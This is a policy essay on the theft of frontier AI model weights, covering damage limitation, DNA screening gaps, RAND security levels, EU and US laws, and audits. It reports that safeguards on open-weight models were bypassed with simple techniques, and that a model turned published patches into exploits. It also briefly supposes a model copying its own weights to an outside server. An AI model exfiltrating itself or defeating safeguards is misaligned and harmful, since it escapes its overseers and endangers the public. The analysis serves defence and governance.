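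Once the weights are public, volunteers will probably compress them within days, as they did with R1, and people with expensive desktop computers can run the compressed version at home. Cloud companies could still ban the model by name and look for its fingerprint. Those measures would not stop home users, but they would deter ordinary businesses, which have other models to choose from, and expose anyone selling access to many customers, since such a service needs many chips and has to advertise.

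## Reducing the harm when copies cannot be recovered

When people can run a stolen model at home, no government can stop them all from using it. But it can make the model's abilities less useful without finding the copies. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less useful to a criminal if the software's makers have already fixed them. The government and the model's developer would first work out what the stolen model can do. They would then warn the people it could harm, help them fix the weaknesses it could exploit, and watch for attacks that use it.

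### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced a similar problem in 2017, after it lost a hacking tool called EternalBlue. The tool exploited a flaw in the software that Windows computers use to share files over a network. It let an attacker take over a computer without a password or a click from the user. According to the Washington Post, the NSA had used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

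In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had NSA tools, and in January 2017 it advertised a set for Windows. The Post reported that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the Windows tools, on 14 April. On 12 May, WannaCry began using it to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

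Because of the warning, Microsoft released a fix 31 days before the tool became public and 59 days before the WannaCry attack. Computers with the fix were safe from WannaCry's way of spreading. Without the warning, Microsoft would have started work on the fix only after any criminal could get the tool.

WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other health services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The infected organisations had not installed the fix or were using versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. In March and again in April, the NHS's technology agency had told them to install the fix. Microsoft released a free fix for Windows XP, which some hospitals still used, only after the attack had begun.

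Watching for attacks also helped. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it that afternoon. This turned out to stop most new infections, because the program shut itself down if the address answered. Defenders can't count on attackers making such a mistake.

On 27 June, 15 weeks after Microsoft's fix, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which combined EternalBlue with a way of stealing passwords. It could spread from one computer without the fix to others on the same network that had the fix. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

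### Establishing what a stolen model can do

After its hacking tools were stolen, the NSA could tell Microsoft which flaw to fix. If a hacking model were stolen, nobody would have a list of flaws to fix, because the model could find new ones in software from thousands of makers. The developer can start a list by running its own copy of the model on important software and reporting the flaws it finds, but the thief can search at the same time.

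Testing a model's abilities from scratch takes weeks. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, finished its assessment of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the Chinese company Z.ai released it. A developer that had tested its model before the theft could hand over the results the same day. Those tests should include a version of the model without safeguards, since a thief can remove them.

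Even good tests may understate what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks its own tests of open-weight models did so slightly, because it didn't try every way of improving the models' performance (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A thief would have months to try methods that testers had not.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start without waiting for a theft. Selected companies and open-source programmers got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to catch up.

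They did so within about five months, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. They found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks, and in their tests simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that comparison, but it also had an interest in reporting a longer head start for itself.

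Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the programmers who maintain the software | 5,087 |
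| Acknowledged by those programmers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower count from the security company VulnCheck, with 217 flaws fixed and another 4,866 reported. VulnCheck used Anthropic's public list of individual flaws, which shows fewer fixes than the running total. The list gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while the models found almost 12,000 more possible flaws, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

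Most of the delay comes from people checking what the models find and then writing fixes. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human checking as the bottleneck. The new service lets maintainers receive findings directly, which moves some of the checking to them. Anthropic has sent more than half of its reports without an outside check, and some of them are wrong, so some of the reports that remain unfixed need no fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws.

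The totals also leave out part of the benefit. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Large companies with paid security staff have probably gained more from the head start than volunteers.

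An early warning is useful because it lets defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but attackers may not have found the others yet.

### Between the fix and its installation

Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainers release a corrected version, but users may not install it for months, as WannaCry showed. A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the web browser Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one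 click from the victim.

From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping the flaw secret for three months no longer protects anyone. The policy makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as the programs that run power stations, and this software would stay exposed to a stolen model the longest.

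Finding more flaws doesn't help if nobody has time to deal with them. After a wave of serious flaws in October 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were already under strain. A government preparing for a stolen model might therefore do more good by paying people to write and install fixes than to find more flaws. Hospitals could also disconnect old machines they can't update, which would have protected some of them from WannaCry.

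### Screening DNA orders

Vaccines take much longer to produce than most software fixes. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and that was unusually fast. Governments can instead try to stop people from turning a model's advice into a weapon. Anyone building a virus from its genetic sequence would need DNA, and the easiest way to get it is to order it from a company.

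Many of these companies screen their orders. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to do this. The group estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

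No country appears to have a law in force that requires every DNA company to screen. The United States adopted rules in 2024 that would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law.

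Voluntary screening has large gaps. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus by splitting it into fragments and attaching harmless DNA to them. They ordered the fragments from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. A buyer can also avoid the companies by using a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory.

AI can make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign known toxins so that they had different sequences but might still work. Screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. After an update, it caught about 97% of those most likely to work. The weakness had to be found before anyone could fix it, so test results for a stolen model would be useful to DNA companies as well as to software makers.

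Even perfect screening of DNA orders would miss weapons that need no made-to-order DNA, such as a poisonous chemical or bacteria grown from a natural sample. Screening would hinder a terrorist with a stolen model and no laboratory contacts much more than a state with its own DNA synthesis machines.

### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model loses most of its commercial value once anyone can download an equally good one for free, and in 2026 this has usually taken several months. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag between the best private and open-weight models since January at four months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on general test scores.

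Open-weight models lag further behind private models in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on GLM-5.3. In July, AISI had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched private models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require longer planning, it only matched a model almost seven months older.

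All these estimates measure the lag from the private model's release, so a thief who stole a model three months before its release would have a lead three months longer. The lag would also grow if the Chinese companies that now publish the best open-weight models kept them private.

A dangerous ability doesn't fade in the same way, because it stays useful as long as its targets are vulnerable. In August 2018, 17 months after Microsoft released a fix, a version of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. If a stolen model could help someone make a virus that infects people, that help would stay dangerous until there was a vaccine or treatment.

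The theft matters less with time, because attackers no longer need the stolen copy once an open-weight model can do the same harm. On the 2026 estimates, the theft of a newly released hacking model would give attackers its abilities roughly half a year early. Defenders would have that much less time to prepare, but most of their work would still be useful, because they would probably have faced an equally capable open-weight model anyway. The half-year estimate may not apply to biological weapons, since AISI, Lee and Barry measured only hacking.

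### What an emergency plan would contain

Preparation takes months, so a government would need to do much of it before a theft. An emergency plan for stolen weights would include:

- the officials who take the developer's call at any hour, and who among them can order a response
- test results for the model with its safeguards removed
- contacts at hosting, cloud and DNA companies, with the model's hashes and fingerprints ready to send
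- the software makers, hospitals and utilities that would get a private warning first
- a way to give defenders access to the developer's own copy within hours, and money for fixing what they find
- a list of signs that someone is using the model, such as a sudden rise in attacks through previously unknown flaws.

Tracing an attack to a stolen model is difficult because an attack rarely shows which model helped to plan it. OpenAI could check its own logs after the Hugging Face break-in, but investigators would not have a thief's logs.

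Officials would also have to decide when to tell the public. A private warning gives defenders time before more criminals start looking for the files, but it may leave other people unaware of the danger. When Microsoft released its fix in March 2017, it didn't say that the NSA had lost a tool that exploited the flaw. Hospitals therefore had little reason to treat that fix as more urgent than other critical ones. Once the weights are public, officials have much less reason for secrecy.

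No government appears to have published a plan for stolen weights. The closest American document may be a guide that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in January 2025 after two exercises with AI companies. It mainly explains how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to the government's existing guides for responding to cyberattacks. Governments may have secret plans, but hospitals and DNA companies can't prepare for their roles in them without seeing them.

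## Security rules that developers must follow

Governments can also act before a theft by requiring developers to protect their models' weights. The European Union requires this for the most capable models. California makes large developers publish a security plan and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The US federal government relies on voluntary promises. None of them sets a precise level of protection. RAND proposed a scale of protection levels in 2024, and some developers now refer to it.

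### RAND's five security levels

RAND consulted more than 30 security and AI experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the most capable attacker that each could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures it adds |
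|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
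| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

SL2 offers little protection against employees, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks for a developer at that level. Some of the experts thought a developer could not secure the weights without cutting the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

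RAND's experts also disagreed about the hardware limit on outgoing data, which relies on the weights being much larger than the answers a model produces. A 750-word answer takes up only about five kilobytes, so a connection slow enough to make copying a terabyte take nine days could still deliver around 250 answers a second. Some of the experts thought developers could adopt such limits with little inconvenience, but others expected them to seriously harm ordinary work without stopping thieves.

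In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the measures could take years. The hardest problem is that a hosted model must answer users over the internet, and RAND did not believe standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. RAND also warned that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would need far more investment than developers seemed likely to make, though it did not grade individual companies.

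The upper security levels are based on informed guesses. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation, and no public test has settled the disagreement.

### What developers say about their own security

No leading developer appears to claim publicly that it has reached SL4 or SL5. Anthropic has given one of the more detailed accounts of its security. It introduced a standard called ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4.6 under the same standard in February 2026. Two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how much data can leave the systems that hold them.

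ASL-3 is supposed to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most dishonest employees. It does not cover state hackers who specifically target Anthropic. Shortly before the standard took effect, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders. ASL-3 is therefore close to RAND's SL3 against outside criminals but weaker against employees.

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's verdict on SL5 to illustrate that one company might be unable to achieve some protections alone. That November, it decided to delay training a new model, partly to improve the security of its weights, which suggests that it did not consider its existing protection good enough for that model.

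Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are for the whole industry, because a developer's precautions achieve less if a thief can take an equally capable model from a competitor. Google does not appear to have said which level it has reached.

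OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for any model whose abilities the company rates "High". In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework describes strict access controls, monitoring and independent audits, but does not match them to a RAND security level.

xAI made a bolder claim in August 2025, when its risk framework stated that its security could prevent a motivated attacker from outside government from stealing critical information about its models. That same month, by its own account, the company discovered that Xuechen Li had copied its source code. The claim about model information may still have been true, but the episode is a reason to want someone other than the developer to check.

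### The laws in Europe, California and New York

Of the three laws in the table, only the European one requires developers to protect the weights. The two American laws require developers to have a plan for protecting the weights and penalise those that break their own plan. All three also have reporting duties that apply only after an incident.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
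|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training calculations | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ calculations and annual revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds as California |
| Protection of weights | "Adequate" cybersecurity | A published plan, which the developer must follow | A published plan, which the developer must follow |
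| Deadline for reporting a theft | "Without undue delay"; five days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Who enforces it | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
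| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the European maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times the Californian maximum for a single violation.

#### The European Union

The AI Act's cybersecurity duty covers the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act's introductory text suggests securing the weights as one way to prevent theft and accidental leaks. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it is capable enough. Developers that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

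The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign still has to obey the Act and may have to show the Commission how it complies by other means.

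Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. A March 2025 draft required at least RAND's SL3, but the final version doesn't specify a RAND level. It requires signatories to keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, restrict access to them, and have outsiders review their security. Signatories may instead use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

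The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Because open-weight models have been catching up within months, the Code might let a developer stop protecting a model within a year of releasing it. That is reasonable if the open-weight model has the same dangerous abilities, but less so if the older private model is still better at hacking.

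Signatories to the Code have five days from when they learn of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to report it. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a theft until somebody misuses the model.

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, and the Commission has been able to fine the developer. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but withdrawing a hosted model would not remove a stolen copy.

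#### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, but sets no minimum level of protection. A developer that promised only SL2 protection and delivered it would not obviously break the law, while one that promised SL4 and delivered SL3 could face a fine. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less.

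Developers may also remove details from the published plan to protect trade secrets, public safety or their own cybersecurity. This is reasonable, since a full description of the defences would help a thief, but it leaves the public with general statements that are hard to check. The law does not require an outside audit, though it does protect employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the most likely to notice that a company is ignoring its plan.

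SB 53's reporting rule has a large gap because the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone had used the model would usually have no duty to tell the state. If an incident qualifies and puts people in imminent danger, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

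*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect how other American states and foreign governments regulate AI. New York has already followed California closely.

#### New York

New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if there was evidence that the theft had increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

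Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline, which is faster than California's, but adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. That change removed the rule that would have made the deadline most useful after a theft.

The length of the deadline matters if the weights are spreading. If one copy exists when the developer discovers the theft and the number doubles daily, there will be eight copies after New York's 72 hours, 32 after the European Code's five days, and almost 33,000 after California's 15 days. But a developer can call the FBI on the first day even if no law requires it.

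Investors may learn of a theft before a state safety agency does. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay for national security. The rule applies even if no one is injured, but it covers only listed companies, and disclosure alerts the public, including other criminals, to the theft.

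### Federal policy in the United States

The federal government once asked developers how they protected their weights. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the Biden administration they would invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. That October, Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of dual-use models to report who owned and held the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. The requirement applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

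The order did not require any particular protection. A developer with poor security could have complied by describing it accurately, although officials would then have known about the problem. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies work with developers to protect their models from hackers and insiders, but made nothing compulsory. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* reports that an order Trump signed in 2026 covers government access to models before their release and tells agencies to work with industry volunteers to find and fix software flaws. That August, the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others went over a framework for evaluating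 models, but the White House would not release it publicly, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework covers the security of model weights.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI is "super intelligence") followed on 29 September 2026, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks in the two-page accord: internal controls, a company team that tests them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of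 self-regulation.

In early December, the companies agreed to dates for these commitments. By 31 December 2026, each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start a month before the standards exist.

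None of the reported commitments mentions protecting weights. The controls concern how models behave, and companies must "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This could help if a model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, but it would do little to stop a spy from copying them. A company could choose to include weight security in its internal standards. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run models for OpenAI and Anthropic, are not among the signatories.

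### SB 1047 and copies outside the developer's control

California came close to a stronger law in 2024 with SB 1047, which was vetoed. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which the bill defined as stopping the model's training and any copies or derivatives the developer controlled.

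The last two conditions excluded stolen copies and copies that other people had downloaded from a developer that published its weights. Open-source programmers had feared that an earlier draft would make developers responsible for switching off other people's copies, making it legally impossible to publish a large model. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, changed the wording to make clear that developers would not have this responsibility.

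SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections in place before training began. The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled attackers, often working for states, who stay inside a network for a long time. If a theft clearly increased the risk of serious harm, the developer would have had 72 hours to report it to the attorney general. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit.

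Newsom objected that the bill targeted models for their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, had no shutdown requirement, mandatory audit or minimum standard of protection. The audit and the minimum standard might have made a theft less likely.

### What an auditor can verify

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), auditors can assess weight security and should include model theft among the risks they examine. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the next level, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level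 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. An auditor hired under the Accord in December 2026 therefore has to trust the company to some extent.

An auditor with good access can still learn a lot about weight security. They can compare the list of people with access to the weights against the company's policy, check where the encryption keys are kept, read the logs, and look for copies missing from the company's register. They can also try to smuggle out a harmless file as large as the weights to see whether anyone notices. RAND recommends tests of this kind at SL4.

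An auditor can't prove that nobody has already stolen the weights. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and a capable intruder may have altered the logs. The auditor also can't find every unknown flaw in the software, or be sure of seeing every copy of the weights if an employee has made a secret one. If a test team fails to break in, that is useful evidence that the defenses would stop criminals with similar skills, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a foreign intelligence service with more time and better tools.

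An auditor can certify that a developer has adopted the measures on RAND's SL4 list, but not that those measures would work against the attackers SL4 is meant to stop. RAND said its lists were neither a complete standard nor a system for judging compliance. A regulator that turned them into law would need to update them as attackers improved.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software. A favorable audit could stop being accurate once a company adds a cloud partner or gives a research team its own copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits with automatic monitoring and a new review after any major change.

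The auditors need checking too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors under the Accord. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from a formal system for approving them. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American companies' accounts. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. They also want alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors, since an auditor who reports that a company's weights are easy to steal may lose the client.

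## Whether irreversible spread justifies compulsory security

The case for making developers protect their weights starts from how little a government can do after a theft. It has four steps:

1. Once copies have spread, nobody can reliably recall them.
2. Most of the harm falls on outsiders, such as a hospital whose computers somebody attacks with the stolen model.
3. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on protection.
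4. Strong protection takes years to build and is useless after the theft, so the state should require it before a dangerous model exists.

The second and third steps are familiar from other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of American security rules, found similar reasoning behind the rules for chemical plants. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a high-risk site, and a company has little commercial reason to consider the risk to all of them when it decides how much to spend on security. Officials have been unable to enforce the chemical plant rules since the legal authority for them expired in 2023.

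### The stolen-weights scenario

Wasil and colleagues make the argument most fully in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. In their scenario, an American company has a model that seems to speed up its AI research tenfold. The company plans to stop development for at least a few months while it works out how to control the model. Before it finishes, a foreign state gets the weights, probably with an employee's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. The state may lose control of these new models or use them to attack other countries.

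Once stolen weights have spread, the American government "has few options", because nobody can "unrelease" them and any remedy may need the cooperation of everyone who holds them. Wasil and colleagues therefore want the government to do most of its preparation before a theft. At that stage, officials could lock down the data centre, negotiate with the suspected attacker or disrupt its hacking operations. For models above a certain level of ability, especially those that could automate AI research, the government could require developers to keep the weights in a data centre with no outside connection.

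The scenario is invented, so it is no evidence of how likely such a theft is. It also supports ordinary security rules less than it appears to. The fictional company already limits access to the weights, runs a programme against disloyal insiders and has outsiders test its defences, yet it still loses the model. A law requiring only those measures would not have prevented the theft. The scenario supports much stricter protection for very few models, such as cutting them off from outside networks. That would be expensive, because the company could no longer sell online access to them.

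### What security is worth

Suppose a security rule lowers the chance of theft by d over the period in which the model is dangerous. If the model's spread would cost society L, and containment averts a share m of that loss, the rule is worth up to

d(1 − m)L

and is worth having only if it costs less.

Suppose a security rule cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 4%, and a theft would cause a loss of $50 billion, about five times the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya. The rule is worth up to $2.7 billion (0.06 × 0.9 × $50 billion) if containment would avert a tenth of the loss, but only $0.6 billion if it would avert four-fifths.

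These inputs are illustrative. The loss is the least certain, because it might be close to zero or, if the model helped someone start a pandemic, trillions of dollars. A 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster alone adds $50 billion to the expected loss. The value of d is also little more than a guess, since there are no confirmed thefts to count and no public tests against a state's best hackers. Containment is somewhat easier to estimate, because m usually lies between zero and one and there are precedents from other kinds of files.

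The first step of the argument also has a gap, because m in the formula measures harm, which can be reduced even after a model spreads. Just Security describes a model whose weights are public as existing "permanently, beyond anyone's power to withdraw". That is true of the files, but software makers can still avert harm by fixing the flaws a model could exploit. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can also reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

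Ji and Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), want the government to measure the country's exposure to cyberattacks, test how well systems withstand them and shorten recovery times, all of which would raise m. With the chance of theft still at 10%, raising m from 0.1 to 0.2 would be worth $500 million, and the same work would help against attackers who use open-weight models or no AI at all. A government with a limited budget should therefore compare spending on these measures with spending on model security before it assumes that model security comes first.

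The formula also makes the third step of the argument precise. If only a tenth of the loss fell on the developer, protection worth $2.7 billion to society would be worth $270 million to the company. The company would have no financial reason to adopt a measure costing $1 billion, even though society would gain from it.

### Whether any security can stop a state

Some security experts think a determined state will steal the weights whatever a developer does. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* puts their case well before rejecting it. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose among many ways in. Stuxnet reportedly cost about a billion dollars and worked despite Iran's serious precautions. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government. An AI company is harder to lock down because it depends on foreign staff and constantly changes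 its software, and trying might slow its research so much that it lost the lead it was protecting.

War on the Rocks (2025) argues for military-grade security. It cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important AI secrets, including weights. If so, compulsory security would come too late for some models, though no public evidence confirms such a theft.

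Brundage replies that developers don't have to protect everything. An employee can leave the building with a research idea in their head, but not with a terabyte of model weights. Almost all users, including most of a company's own researchers, need only the model's answers, not its weights, so strict limits on outgoing data need not stop their work. Companies already protect the secret keys behind internet commerce in a similar way, although billions of people rely on them. The goal is to make stealing a model cost more than training one. But that might not deter a state short of chips, which may be unable to train an equivalent model at any price.

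Partial security also reduces the number of possible thieves. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that a leading intelligence service that stole a model would probably guard its copy, since it doesn't want terrorists to have the model either. Stopping everyone except a few such services could therefore prevent most of the spread.

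A government hacking team could resolve much of this disagreement by spending a year trying to steal the weights from a working data centre with RAND's SL4 protections. If it succeeded easily, a rule requiring SL4 would do little to stop states. Either way, a rule requiring SL5 would be premature because some of the necessary equipment doesn't exist. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, and Brundage wants public money for confidential computing and software designs that companies can share.

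### Whether open-weight models make theft unimportant

A law against theft achieves little if anyone can soon download an equally dangerous model. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that "you can't regulate your way out of" an ability that open-weight models already have. It cites a test in which all eight models, some of them open-weight, found the same software flaw.

That test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because finding one flaw is much easier than building a complete attack. But the objection does change the calculation. If open-weight models catch up half a year after the theft, L should include only the harm that the theft brings forward. If the $50 billion in damage was spread evenly over three years, half a year's share is $8.3 billion, and the rule's value falls from $2.7 billion to $450 million. The true figure would probably be higher, since defenders are least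 prepared in the first months, and higher still for a model stolen long before its release. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes these internal models as the greatest risk for that reason.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives another reason to expect a smaller loss. If companies improve their models mainly by using more computing power for each answer, a thief saves the cost of training but still has to pay for that computing power. Like limits on chips, this cost would restrict large-scale use more than it would restrict a single attack.

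Both sides could settle most of this disagreement by testing whether the best open-weight models can already do the particular harm that worries them. Governments have little reason to make anyone guard a private model if an open-weight one can do the same harm, but this objection to compulsory security fails until such a model appears, and for some biological abilities there may not be one yet. If a government made companies guard a dangerous model but let others publish an equally capable one, it would only delay the spread of those abilities.

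### Small companies and defenders

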